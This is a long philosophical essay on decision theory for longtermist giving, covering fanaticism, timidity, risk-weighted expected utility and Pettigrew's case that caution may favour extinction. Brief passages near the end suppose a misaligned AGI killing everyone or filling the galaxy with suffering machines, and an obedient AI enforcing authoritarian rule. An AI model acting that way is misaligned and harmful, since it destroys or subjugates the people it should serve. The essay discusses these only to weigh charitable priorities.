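Timidity has the same effect when the original prize is small and unlikely, so it is more than a reasonable reluctance to risk something enormous. Suppose a raffle has a 10% chance of setting off a machine that saves 1,000 lives. A first change to the machine makes it save 10,000 lives in 99% of the cases where it goes off and 999 in the rest. A second makes it save 100,000 lives or, in the same rare failures, 998. Each change multiplies the usual number of survivors by ten and, at worst, saves one fewer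 life. After a thousand changes, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives, and in the failures it saves nobody. If every change was an improvement, the final machine is better than the first. A timid rule has to deny that conclusion in some case of this kind.

Wilkinson adds a dilemma. Suppose a donor thinks that a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving lives, however many, is never better than saving a thousand for certain. If the donor thinks that such a chance can be better than saving one life for certain, then multiplying the numbers of lives by a thousand reverses the donor's ranking, although the choice has the same structure. If the donor thinks that it can never be better than saving one life, or than any smaller benefit, for certain, then somewhere between one in a trillion and certainty there are two probabilities, as close together as one likes, such that no prize at the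 lower one is better than the most trivial benefit at the higher one. Wilkinson finds both positions absurd. The first seems easier to accept, because someone may reasonably take more risks when little is at stake. Wilkinson replies that this makes sense for money, which is worth less to people the more they have, but not for lives of equal value.

### Lives that the choice cannot affect

The average view in population ethics holds that the best outcome is the one with the highest average well-being. A well-known objection is that, on this view, whether to have a child could depend on how well people lived in ancient Egypt, because their lives are part of the average. Beckstead, Thomas and Wilkinson argue that anyone who rejects fanaticism faces the same objection.

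Barrett illustrates this with an example that treats a probability of one in five as tiny, so that the numbers fit in a table. In the example, someone thinks that a one-in-five chance of saving 1,000 lives is no better than saving one life for certain. Neither option affects the people in a distant galaxy, whose number depends on which of five equally likely cases is true.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 | Case 5 |
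|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sure thing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Distant lives | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Gamble + distant lives | 1,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Sure thing + distant lives | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

In the bottom two rows, each option has a one-in-five chance of each of the totals 1, 2, 3 and 4. They differ only in the remaining fifth of cases, where the gamble gives 1,000 and the sure thing gives 5. The gamble now stochastically dominates the sure thing, so counting people whom the donor can neither help nor harm has made it the better option.

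In this example the distant population depends on the same chance event as the gamble. Wilkinson removes that feature by using Tarsney's result that wide enough uncertainty about lives independent of that event can have the same effect. Wilkinson's example is the Indus Valley civilisation, which lasted from about 3300 to 1300 BCE and is less well understood than ancient Egypt. A donor who rejects fanaticism may have to prefer the gamble because they don't know how much good and bad that civilisation contained. Yet years of archaeology could settle the question, and the donor already knows that, whatever the archaeologists found, they would then not prefer the gamble to the sure thing.

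### Russell on both arguments

Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, agrees that these results are strange but isn't persuaded by either argument. The argument from distant galaxies depends on separability, the principle that adding the same unaffected lives to two options never changes which is better. Russell tests this principle with a version of the St. Petersburg game, in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The game produces two happy lives if the coin lands heads on the first toss, four if on the second, eight if on the third, and so on.

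Call this game W. Games X and Y have the same probabilities as W, but each possible result is one life smaller, so W is better than either. If separability holds, W here and W in a distant galaxy must be better than X here and Y there. But an extra coin flip can link X and Y. If the coin lands heads, X gives one life and Y gives one of the larger results, and if it lands tails, they swap.

| | Heads, 1st toss | Heads, 2nd | Heads, 3rd | Tails, 1st toss | Tails, 2nd | Tails, 3rd |
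|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 2 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| X | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| Y | 3 | 7 | 15 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X + Y | 4 | 8 | 16 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| W + W | 4 | 8 | 16 | 4 | 8 | 16 |

The last two rows are identical in every column, however long the game goes on. So the two pairs are equally good, which contradicts separability. Anyone who accepts stochastic dominance and thinks only the number of happy lives counts has to give up separability, whether or not they are a fanatic. Barrett concludes that fanatics can't use separability against their opponents.

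Limiting separability to gambles with finitely many possible results repairs the argument, because the weaker principle is consistent with stochastic dominance and still leads to fanaticism. Russell leaves open whether there is any reason to accept the limited principle that isn't also a reason to accept the general one. One can also keep full separability by denying that gains in one place can always make up for losses in another. A distant galaxy would then become so full of value that extra happy lives there could not make up for losses here. This avoids the contradiction and, in the models Russell considers, fanaticism as well, but it makes the location of a life morally important.

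The Indus Valley argument has a similar weakness. It relies on the assumption that if an option would be no better no matter what one learned, it is no better now. Russell proves that this assumption and stochastic dominance together imply that fanaticism is false, so they can't support an argument for it. A weaker assumption, which covers only finitely many possible discoveries, supports fanaticism about good outcomes or about bad ones, given some further premises.

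A formula shows why bad outcomes matter here. Suppose a donor assigns n happy lives a utility of −1/2ⁿ. Zero lives score −1, one scores −½, two score −¼, and the score never reaches zero, however many lives there are. This donor won't give up a certain good for a tiny chance of a vast happy population, and adding the same number of happy lives to every outcome never changes the donor's ranking. But if miserable lives count as negative values of n, one scores −2, ten score −1,024, and there is no lower limit. The donor is not fanatical about happiness but would make any sacrifice to avoid a tiny chance of suffering on a large enough scale. For such a donor, the case for AI safety would rest on futures in which conscious machines suffer, and the number of happy lives at stake would hardly count.

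### What goes wrong for fanatics

Each possible length of the St. Petersburg game adds one life to its expected value, because a 1/2 chance of two lives, a 1/4 chance of four, a 1/8 chance of eight, and so on are each worth one life. The game has no maximum length, so its expected value is infinite, although every possible result is a finite number of lives. Someone who accepts this value must consider the game better than any result it could have.

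Beckstead and Thomas show that every reckless rule, not just expected value, leads to a game of this kind. Under a reckless rule, for any good there is a prize so great that a one-in-two chance of it is better than getting that good for certain. There is also a second prize so great that a one-in-four chance of it is better than getting the first prize for certain, and so on without end. A game that offers all these prizes with these probabilities is better than each of its possible results.

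This can lead to a bad series of trades. Suppose a fanatic must choose between two separate games, A and B, and B gives one more life than A would for a game of the same length. The fanatic rightly chooses B. The coin lands heads on the third toss, so B yields nine lives. The fanatic values the unplayed game A at more than nine lives, so they swap. They would have swapped whatever B had yielded. So although the fanatic chose B over A, they were certain to end up with A.

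This can't happen if there is a limit on how many lives a game can produce. A St. Petersburg game that stops after 40 tosses and gives nothing if the coin never lands heads has an expected value of 40 lives, so someone who had just won a thousand would keep them. The benchmark comparison, with at most 10¹⁴ lives at stake, avoids the paradox for the same reason. The paradox is evidence against fanaticism as a general principle, but a longtermist can accept that and still think this calculation is sound. Russell is more worried about unlimited cases, because there are infinitely many possibilities for what our universe is like and some of them are extremely good or bad.

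Infinite outcomes cause a further problem. If some finite prize makes a tiny chance better than a sure good, an infinite prize must too. A reckless person therefore prefers any chance of an infinite good to any finite good. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants of ours who are almost sure that infinite value is impossible. If they were reckless, they would probably spend nearly everything they had on looking for it instead of building a utopia, and would continue even as they grew more certain of failure.

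Beckstead and Thomas think the problem may be less serious in practice, because a flourishing, long-lasting civilisation is also in the best position to find infinite value, if there is any. Someone could then recommend the same AI safety work either to protect ordinary future lives or to improve the chance of finding infinite value. But the remote possibility of infinite value would be the main reason to prevent a catastrophe, and the trillions of ordinary lives would hardly count.

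### Going round in circles

People could respond to these costs of fanaticism by committing never to trade a sure benefit for a small enough probability of a larger one, but Tarsney (2023) argues in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* that this commitment leads to circular preferences.

He first distinguishes small probabilities from small differences in probability. A voter's candidate already has some middling chance of winning, and one vote raises it slightly. Existential risk is similar. In the benchmark comparison, $1 billion cuts the chance of an AI catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.099%, and humanity will probably survive whether or not anyone spends the money. A person who objects to giving up sure benefits for tiny chances should object here too. Their principle has to cover every small shift in probability from a worse outcome to a better one, whatever the starting point.

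The next table applies Tarsney's proof to a person who counts one in four as a small probability and one extra life as a large enough benefit. It shows the number of lives saved in each of four equally likely cases.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| After 1 trade | 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| After 2 trades | 2 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| After 3 trades | 3 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
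| After 4 trades | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Each trade adds one life in all four cases and takes away five in one of them, a different one each time. The person accepts each trade because they prefer a certain benefit to a one-in-four chance of avoiding a loss, however large the loss. After four trades they save four lives for certain, when they could have saved five. They must prefer saving five to saving four, so their preferences are circular. Each trade adds one life and subtracts a quarter of five, which lowers the expected number of lives saved by a quarter of a life, so four trades lower it by one life.

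Lowering the threshold doesn't avoid the circle. If a chance must be as low as one in a trillion to count as small, the proof needs a trillion cases and a trillion trades, and each trade takes away a trillion and one lives in one of the cases. Tarsney grants that such a long circle is less embarrassing, since nobody would complete it, but he still considers it a serious problem. The proof otherwise assumes only that there is always some way to make an outcome better and that people should prefer a better outcome for certain to a worse one for certain. Bounded utility and the usual forms of small-probability discounting don't produce circles, so they must sometimes let a tiny shift in probability outweigh a sure benefit.

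Tarsney defends a position between the two sides, which he calls permissivism, on which people may rationally either take such gambles or refuse them. The version he favours lets preferences be incomplete, so a person may regard neither of two options as better without regarding them as equally good. Such a person could start the series of trades above without having to finish it. Each time they accept a trade, they commit to treating the new option as at least as good as the old one. After three trades, they are committed to treating their position as at least as good as five lives for certain, and therefore better than four, so they refuse the last trade.

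If permissivism covers the benchmark comparison, donors may fund either AI safety or bednets. This is a much weaker conclusion than the longtermist claim that AI safety is better. But it means a critic can't call longtermists irrational merely for acting on a small probability.

### A vague boundary

Barrett defends what he calls moderation, the view that people should reject fanaticism and may treat some probabilities as negligible. He replies to the devil's trades by comparing them to the ancient puzzle of the heap. Removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, but it doesn't follow that a single grain is a heap. Similarly, a slight fall in probability never seems to make a chance negligible, though a chance of one in 10²¹ clearly is. Barrett therefore accepts that a large enough prize makes up for a slight fall in probability only when the probabilities before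 and after the fall are both big enough to count. The boundary between negligible probabilities and the rest is vague.

A vague boundary for negligible probabilities explains why no single trade looks like the mistake. It doesn't remove timidity, because near the boundary an enormous prize can still fail to make up for a slight fall in probability. It is also of limited help to a donor, because it doesn't settle whether a probability of 1 in 100,000 is negligible, or whether 1 in 10 billion is negligible for a single gift.

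The next table lists what each position has to give up, assuming that everyone keeps stochastic dominance.

| Position | What it must give up |
|---|---|
| Fanaticism | The principle that no gamble is better than every one of its possible results |
| Moderation | The principle that a large enough prize always makes up for a slight fall in probability, and either separability for gambles with finitely many results or the idea that gains in one place can always make up for losses in another |
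| Refusing every small shift in probability in exchange for a sure benefit | The principle that preferences never go round in a circle |
| Tarsney's permissivism | The same principles as moderation, and the idea that of any two options one is better or they are equally good |
| Non-transitivity | The principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, A is better than C |

### Uncertainty about the rule

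Since every position has drawbacks, few people can be certain which one is right. Someone might think a bounded rule is probably correct but give expected value maximization a small chance of being right. What should they do when the two rules lead to different choices?

Beckstead and Thomas argue that on one popular approach they should act like fanatics. The approach treats uncertainty about rules like any other uncertainty and has two parts. First, a person's overall preferences should maximise the expectation of some utility function. Second, if every rule they give any credence to ranks A at least as high as B, and one ranks it higher, they should prefer A. If each of those rules also maximises the expectation of a utility function, a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi implies that the person's overall utility function must be a weighted sum of the functions that the rules use:

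u = α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₙuₙ

Every weight α is above zero, so if even one of the functions on the right has no upper limit, the sum has none either, and the person's preferences are reckless. A small weight only means that the prize must be larger before expected value determines the choice.

In the benchmark comparison, with 10¹⁴ lives at stake, the AI option has 4,000 times the expected value of the bednets. Suppose a rival rule values the bednets just as highly as expected value does but gives the AI option no value. If a person weights each rule by their credence in it, the AI option comes out ahead whenever their credence in expected value exceeds 1 in 4,000. This result depends on measuring both rules on a common scale, and there is no agreed way to do that. The theorem needs no such scale, but it doesn't fix the weights, so it can't settle any particular choice.

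The conclusion is avoidable. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman hold that people should act on the theory they find most likely, which means rejecting both parts of the approach. A donor who is 60% confident in a bounded rule would follow it completely, however much was at stake on the other view. Brian Weatherson denies that there are any interesting requirements on how to act under this kind of uncertainty. Beckstead and Thomas regard their result as a possible objection to the popular approach, because it would make a person who gives fanaticism any credence rank any chance of infinite value above any finite value. A longtermist who uses this reasoning to defend work on AI would have to explain why the remotest chance of an infinite good doesn't take priority over preventing the catastrophe.

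## Giving extra weight to bad outcomes

Someone who rejects expected value can keep every probability, however small, in the calculation and give worse outcomes extra weight. This kind of caution, which also leads people to buy insurance, strengthens the case for preventing an AI catastrophe in the benchmark comparison. But a long future might turn out to be terrible, and a cautious enough person may prefer not to take that chance.

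### Risk-weighted expected utility

Buchak's rule scores an option by starting from its worst outcome and adding each possible improvement. Write the utilities from worst to best as u₁, u₂, … uₙ, and let Pᵢ be the probability of getting at least uᵢ. The risk-weighted expected utility (REU) is then:

REU = u₁ + r(P₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(P₃) × (u₃ − u₂) + … + r(Pₙ) × (uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

The risk function r turns each probability into a weight. It rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1, and if r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. A convenient choice is r(p) = pᵏ. With k above 1, each improvement gets a weight smaller than its probability, which leaves more weight on the worse outcomes.

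*Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (Pettigrew 2022) gives the example of Sheila, a birdwatcher who enjoys every new species equally. At one nature reserve she is sure to see 49 new species. At another she will see 100 if the migration hasn't started and none if it has, and she thinks the two equally likely. The second reserve has the higher expected utility, 50 against 49, but its risk-weighted score is 0.5ᵏ × 100, which is 35.4 at k = 1.5 and 25 at k = 2. The first reserve scores 49 at every k, so Sheila prefers it if k is above about 1.03.

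Economists usually represent caution with a curved utility scale, such as the square root of the number of lives. Sheila's scale is straight, and her caution comes entirely from r.

One way to interpret k is to compare the weight on the worse half of the possible outcomes with the weight on the better half. The worse half gets 1.8 times as much weight at k = 1.5 and three times as much at k = 2. According to Mogensen's *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (2024), Buchak thinks a ratio of five, which corresponds to a k of about 2.6, is close to the limit of what is reasonable.

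The best-known reason for allowing such weights is a puzzle that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. Someone chooses a gamble and then draws one of 100 numbered tickets, and the prize depends on both.

| | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble A | $1 million | $5 million | $0 |
| Gamble B | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Gamble C | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
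| Gamble D | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |

People tend to prefer B to A and C to D. Expected utility can't produce both preferences, because A and B pay the same on the first 89 tickets, and so do C and D. Only the last 11 tickets can then matter, and on those A is identical to C and B to D. Buchak's rule can produce both preferences. If $5 million has twice the utility of $1 million and k = 2, A scores 0.99² + 0.1², or 0.9901, and B scores 1, while C scores 0.02 and D scores 0.0121.

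Philosophers disagree about whether these preferences are rational or merely common. Pettigrew once argued, as did Rachael Briggs, that only people who maximise expected utility are rational. Buchak (2020) defends her rule against both in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*.

### A cautious donor and the benchmark comparison

Suppose there are only two possible futures, a catastrophe and a good future with L more lives in it. Let s be the probability of the good future. Counting the catastrophe as zero, the world's score is sᵏ × L. If a donation raises s by a small amount d, the score rises by about

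k × sᵏ⁻¹ × d × L

The same donation has an expected value of d × L, which Buchak's rule multiplies by k × sᵏ⁻¹. Bednets save 250,000 lives in either future, so the rule counts those lives in full at every k.

The next table shows the multiplier for different chances of catastrophe, and the break-even stake at k = 2, assuming $1 billion always cuts the risk by 1 in 100,000.

| Chance of catastrophe | Multiplier at k = 1.5 | Multiplier at k = 2 | Break-even stake at k = 2 (lives) |
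|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.50 | 2.00 | 12.5 billion |
| 5% | 1.46 | 1.90 | 13 billion |
| 50% | 1.06 | 1.00 | 25 billion |
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.20 | 125 billion |
| 99% | 0.15 | 0.02 | 1.25 trillion |

At the benchmark risk of 0.1%, a donor with k = 2 values the AI option almost twice as highly as a donor who maximizes expected value. With 10¹⁴ lives at stake, it is worth nearly 8,000 times as much as the bednets, rather than 4,000 times. Greaves and MacAskill suggest that risk aversion strengthens their case in this sense. They spend only a few lines on the point and treat Buchak's rule and a curved utility scale as interchangeable for their purposes.

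The multiplier falls below 1 when the catastrophe is likely enough (more than 50% likely at k = 2). Preventing a catastrophe is like buying insurance if the good future is probable, but if disaster is the normal expectation, the same donation is more like a lottery ticket, which appeals less to cautious people. Caution therefore gives less support to someone convinced that AI will almost certainly destroy humanity than to someone who thinks the risk is small. Even at a 99% risk, though, the break-even stake is far below 10¹⁴ lives.

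(These weights apply to how the whole world turns out. A donor who applies them to the difference their own gift makes can reach the opposite verdict.)

### Pettigrew's four futures

Catastrophe is the worst possible outcome in the two-outcome model, but Pettigrew adds a future worse than extinction. His unit of value is one year of extraordinarily pleasurable human life, and his two extreme futures each have a constant population of ten billion people for a billion years. The last column of the table shows the results under Buchak's rule with k = 1.5.

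| Future | Value | Probability | Weight at k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| Mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10¹¹ | about 99% | about 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 | about 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

Pettigrew makes the happy future a hundred times more likely than the miserable one because longtermists expect human welfare to keep improving. A donor can do nothing or give to one of two imaginary charities. The Happy Future Fund lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000, the same cut as in the benchmark comparison. The Quiet End Foundation works towards a peaceful, painless end to humanity and raises that chance by the same amount. (Pettigrew describes the change as 1 in 10,000 but uses 1 in 100,000 in his calculation.) The other three futures keep their relative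 probabilities, so lowering the chance of extinction makes all three more likely, including the miserable one.

The Happy Future Fund has the highest expected value. A gift to it raises the chance of the happy future by about 10⁻¹⁰, which adds about a billion units. It raises the chance of the miserable future by only 10⁻¹², which subtracts about 10 million, and the mediocre future adds about a million. The total gain is roughly a billion years of extraordinary life. For comparison, saving a hundred young children from a fatal illness adds about 7,000 years of ordinary life.

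The ranking reverses at k = 1.5. A gift to the Happy Future Fund now lowers the world's score by about 9 million units, a gift to the Quiet End Foundation raises it by about the same amount, and doing nothing ranks between them.

The value of k at which the ranking switches follows from the weights on the two extreme futures. Let p be the probability of the happy future and q that of the miserable one, and suppose a gift raises both by a small proportion e. The happy future's weight is pᵏ, which rises by about k × pᵏ × e. The miserable future's weight is 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ, which is about k × q and rises by k × q × e. The two futures are equally far from zero in value, so their effects cancel when

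pᵏ = q, or (10⁻⁵)ᵏ = 10⁻⁷, which gives k = 7/5 = 1.4

The small benefit from the mediocre future moves the switching point to a k of about 1.41. Someone with that k gives the worse half of the outcomes 1.7 times the weight of the better half, which is well within what Buchak regards as reasonable.

Caution has this effect because it shifts weight from the happy future to the miserable one. At k = 1.5, the happy future gets less than 1% of the weight its probability alone would give it, while the miserable future gets 50% more. The miserable future therefore dominates the sum, and the simplest way to make it less likely is to make every long future less likely.

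### How robust the result is

When Pettigrew varies several of his inputs, the Quiet End Foundation stays ahead at k = 1.5 whatever the initial chance of extinction, and whether a gift changes that chance by 1 in 10 million or 1 in 100. Counting conscious machines doesn't help the Happy Future Fund either, since the machines could suffer in the miserable future as well as flourish in the happy one.

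A longtermist could say that art, science and other achievements make the happy future better without making the miserable one any less bad. To reverse the ranking at k = 1.5, they would have to multiply the happy future's value by between two and three. At k = 1.6, they would have to multiply it by eight or nine.

The result is much more sensitive to the value of the mediocre future, which has a 99% chance of happening. In one version of that future, humanity lasts the full billion years but the total value is only 10¹¹, so an average year of life counts for one hundred-millionth as much as a year in the happy future. If it counted for a millionth as much, the total would be 10¹³, and the Happy Future Fund would come first at every k below about 200. The Fund would also come first over that range if the values stayed the same but the chance of the miserable future were one in a billion instead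 of one in 10 million. Pettigrew's ranking therefore requires both a non-negligible chance of a vast, terrible future and a mediocre future that is worth very little compared with the happy one. Neither assumption is absurd, but a moderately cautious longtermist can reasonably reject either.

Pettigrew does not recommend hastening extinction either. In the abstract of the 2024 version in the philosophy journal *The Monist*, he emphasises that most efforts to make a long happy future more likely also make a long miserable one more likely. He offers this as a challenge to longtermism and remains agnostic about what to conclude from it. He expects many readers to blame the longtermist's theory of value, or the assumption that only good outcomes matter.

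### Making the future better instead of merely longer

The Happy Future Fund can do badly because it makes every surviving future more likely, including the miserable one. Suppose a different donation moves a one-in-a-billion chance from the miserable future directly to the happy one. The chances of getting at least extinction, at least the mediocre future and at least the happy future all rise by one in a billion. The donation therefore stochastically dominates doing nothing. Every term in Buchak's formula is at least as large as before, so the score rises for every k.

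Its value in Pettigrew's units is 20 billion at k = 1, 15 billion at k = 1.5 and 20 billion at k = 2. At k = 1, half of this comes from more happiness and half from less misery. At k = 1.5 and k = 2, almost all of it comes from less misery.

A very small improvement of this kind is enough to justify the gift to the Happy Future Fund. The gift raises the chance of the miserable future by about one in a trillion. At k = 1.5, it would break even if it also shifted a probability of about 0.6 in a trillion from the miserable future to the happy one.

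Pettigrew replies that the Quiet End Foundation could also improve the odds among surviving futures, and he tries a version in which both charities do. At k = 1.5, the Happy Future Fund soon moves ahead. At k = 1.7, it moves ahead only when the mediocre future becomes about five times as likely relative to the miserable one, and the happy future ten times as likely.

But besides supporting these two charities, a donor could work directly against the things that might make a long future miserable, such as permanent totalitarianism or factory farming, as Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) point out in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*. However cautious the donor is, shifting a given amount of probability from a miserable future to a happy or middling one is better than shifting it to extinction. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also doubt that a painless extinction is possible. Even the founder of the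 Voluntary Human Extinction Movement concedes that it would need everyone to comply. Realistic routes to extinction involve disasters such as war, which would make a miserable future more likely for any survivors. Direct work could still be less effective than a painless extinction, because some threats may be hard to eliminate permanently, but this matters little if nobody can bring about such an extinction.

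For AI, much depends on what a catastrophe would lead to. If a misaligned AGI kills everyone and leaves nothing conscious behind, preventing this resembles a gift to the Happy Future Fund, because humanity survives and might later end up in a miserable future. If the AGI instead fills the galaxy with machines that suffer, the catastrophe is itself the miserable future, and a donation that replaces it with a happy one is an improvement at every k. Greaves and MacAskill's emphasis on AI-controlled futures with large populations is therefore more useful to a cautious donor than an appeal to survival alone.

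Getting AI systems to do what their makers intend (alignment in the narrow sense) doesn't guarantee a better outcome. Greaves and MacAskill also describe a scenario in which an authoritarian country develops superintelligent AI first. An AI police force and army could prevent any rebellion or coup, and before dying the leader could pass control to an AI with the same goals. The AI in this scenario is perfectly obedient, yet the result could resemble Pettigrew's miserable future, in which most people may be enslaved to a small oligarchy. A cautious donor therefore has reason to ask who would control an AI system, as well as whether anyone could control it.

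### Caution on behalf of other people

So far k has represented the donor's own attitude to risk. Buchak thinks it is a mistake to use the chooser's own attitude when a choice mainly affects others. Under her Risk Principle, when we choose for another person, we should use their attitude to risk if we know it, and otherwise assume the most cautious attitude that is reasonable. She infers that we should give worse consequences far more weight than better ones when a choice's largest effects fall on many future people, as in climate policy.

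Pettigrew supports a similar idea with a mountaineering example. Eight climbers are roped together, and the leader must decide, without consulting the others, whether to attempt a dangerous stretch. They all care equally about reaching the summit and about avoiding injury, but five would take the risk and three would not. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, which suggests that the more cautious members of a group deserve extra weight.

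He considers Buchak's own principle too strong because it would forbid a gamble on someone's behalf if there were even a one-in-a-million chance that they were too cautious to accept it. In his revised version, the person choosing combines the attitudes that the affected people have or might have, giving more weight to those that are more likely or more cautious. A minority's fear of nuclear power then gets some weight without automatically preventing a government from building power stations. The revised principle covers only choices that might harm someone, so a traveller may book a holiday that will be either good or wonderful without asking whether a companion would prefer one that is certain to be very good.

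Pettigrew suggests that, since most people are risk-averse, even a donor who isn't may have to favour the Quiet End Foundation. He leaves open how to combine people's attitudes to risk, but his own illustration, a weighted average of their risk functions, doesn't clearly support this conclusion. Suppose some people are risk-neutral and the rest have k = 2. A 1 in 100,000 chance of the happy future then has a weight of 1 in 100,000 under the neutral function and 1 in 10 billion under the cautious one, so almost all of the average comes from the neutral people, even if there are few of them. In Pettigrew's model, the Happy Future Fund is the better choice once the neutral functions get about 2% of the total weight.

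Kowalczyk and Venkatesh doubt that a donor needs to consult other people's attitudes, unless the donor is acting as an elected representative or legal proxy. They think the simpler principle that one shouldn't expose people to a serious risk of harm they haven't agreed to explains the mountaineering case. This principle also explains why a doctor may perform a risky but worthwhile operation on a consenting patient without knowing how cautious the patient is, which Pettigrew's principle seems to forbid. They add that complaints about too much caution seem as legitimate as complaints about too little, so it isn't obvious why the cautious should get extra weight.

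### When everyone prefers the other option

Mogensen argues that Pettigrew's method doesn't respect people's attitudes to risk even when everyone has the same attitude. In his example, two people, Afryea and Beom-seok, both have the preferences Allais described, and one draw determines both their prizes.

| | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option E: Afryea | $1 million | $5 million | $0 |
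| Option E: Beom-seok | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |
| Option F: Afryea | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Option F: Beom-seok | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Option F gives Afryea gamble B from the earlier table and Beom-seok gamble C. Option E gives them A and D, so both people prefer F. But whichever ticket is drawn, E and F give the same pair of prizes, and only who gets which prize can differ. If both people get the same welfare from a given sum, total welfare is the same under E and F, and Pettigrew's method ranks them equally.

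Mogensen thinks anyone who takes respect for risk attitudes seriously should choose F. To get that result, one first calculates each person's own risk-weighted expected welfare and then adds up the results. But a consequentialist, who cares only about how good the outcomes are, has no reason to prefer F. Pettigrew aimed his argument at consequentialist longtermists, so he can't easily adopt this method.

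Pettigrew replied in 2023 that we owe others a justifiable choice of risk function, and that a theory of value can settle the rest. Mogensen answers that E and F tie on every risk function. So if two people both wanted F, telling them that the donor used their own risk function would be a poor defence of choosing E. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh draw a different lesson from almost the same example. They think people's preferences about risk probably don't reflect their interests, which would give a donor who wants to help them less reason to defer to those preferences.

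### People who might never exist

Adding up each person's risk-weighted welfare works only if the same people exist in every outcome. Whether humanity survives affects who will ever live, and Mogensen argues that someone who doesn't exist has no level of welfare, not even zero. If so, risk-weighted expected welfare is undefined for anyone who exists in only some outcomes. A donor could count only people who are certain to exist, but the principle would then give almost no guidance about the distant future.

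Another option is to calculate people's prospects on the assumption that their population exists, and then apply Buchak's rule to the possible populations. Mogensen rejects this with an example he credits to Timothy Luke Williamson. In it, there are three equally likely states, everyone has k = 2, and the numbers are levels of welfare.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afryea | 4 | 10 | 0 |
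| Beom-seok | never exists | 0 | 10 |
| Csaba, gamble G | 0 | 0 | never exists |
| Csaba, gamble H | 0 | 0 | 1 |

H differs from G only in giving Csaba a life worth living in state 3, yet H scores lower, at 4.56 compared with 6.67. Under H, states 2 and 3 contain the same three people, so this method groups those states and calculates a cautious value for each person's prospects within the group. It then applies caution again when comparing the group with state 1. Under G, each state contains a different population, so caution applies only once. Mogensen knows of no method that respects people's attitudes to risk in a fixed population and also gives sensible results when the population can vary.

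Kowalczyk and Venkatesh find a related problem, which arises because a choice can affect future people's attitudes to risk. Suppose a couple is deciding where to live before having a child. In a quiet suburb they would have a child who grows up cautious, and in a hectic city centre they would have a different child who grows up bold. Either child would be as likely to have a very happy life as a very unhappy one, but both outcomes would be slightly better in the suburb. If the couple judge each option by the attitude of the child it would produce, they may have to choose the city, because the bold child would think the gamble a good one even though its outcomes are worse.

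Pettigrew's revised principle has a fallback for such cases, which says that one shouldn't take a risk that would be wrong whichever population turned out to exist. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh doubt that every population that might exist over a billion years would be cautious. If they are right, the fallback doesn't apply to the choice between Pettigrew's two charities. Future people's attitudes then wouldn't oblige a donor to be cautious, though the donor might still be cautious for their own reasons.

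### Whether a long view should make planners bolder

Buchak advises being especially careful with choices about the future. Stefánsson, in *Longtermism and social risk-taking*, argues that a government planner who takes the long view should often take more risks than one who doesn't, even if both have the same risk function.

Suppose a policy has a 50% chance of losing one unit of well-being and a 50% chance of gaining two. At k = 2 its score is −1 + 0.5² × 3, or −0.25, so a cautious planner rejects it. Two independent policies of this kind score −0.125 together, and three score about 0.09, so the planner accepts a bundle of three. Gains on some policies tend to offset losses on others, so a bad overall result becomes less likely as the bundle grows. With infinitely many independent policies, the planner would behave like someone who maximises expected utility.

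This requires the planner to treat the policies as a bundle even though they come up one at a time. A planner who would reject the last policy on its own can predict that rejection, and so has a reason to reject the one before it, and so on back to the first. Stefánsson thinks a planner could avoid this by sticking to a plan, or that legislators could bind the planner in advance.

His second argument avoids that problem by counting the risks society faces anyway. He imagines a society whose future well-being will be between −5 and 205 units, most likely 100. At k = 2, adding the single policy to this uncertain future raises its score from 62.03 to 62.27, so the planner now accepts the policy. If the planner were certain that future well-being would be 100, the policy would lower the score to 99.75.

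The first argument doesn't extend to an AI catastrophe, because gifts to prevent one aren't independent gambles. If three policies all succeed or fail together, the bundle scores −0.75, which is worse than one policy alone. No series of later successes could make up for permanent extinction, and Stefánsson excludes gambles that risk a catastrophe. A planner can consistently take risks on tax reform and drug laws while remaining cautious about AI.

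### When it is worse to wait

Buchak's rule has an odd consequence for anyone who would prefer human extinction to the risk of a dystopia. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine two planets, ours and one nearby. On each planet, civilisation has a 70% chance of becoming a utopia if it survives and a 30% chance of becoming a dystopia. Each utopia is worth 100, each dystopia −100 and each extinct planet 0. At k = 2, one surviving planet's future scores −2, so a cautious decision-maker would prefer that planet to be extinct.

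Humanity could end its own civilisation now and leave the other planet alone, an option that scores −2. It could also wait, with a 50% chance that future technology will let it reach the other planet and end civilisation there too. It would then end its own civilisation whether or not the technology had arrived. Waiting scores −15.5, even though it offers a chance to prevent the gamble on the other planet, which the decision-maker thinks is a bad one.

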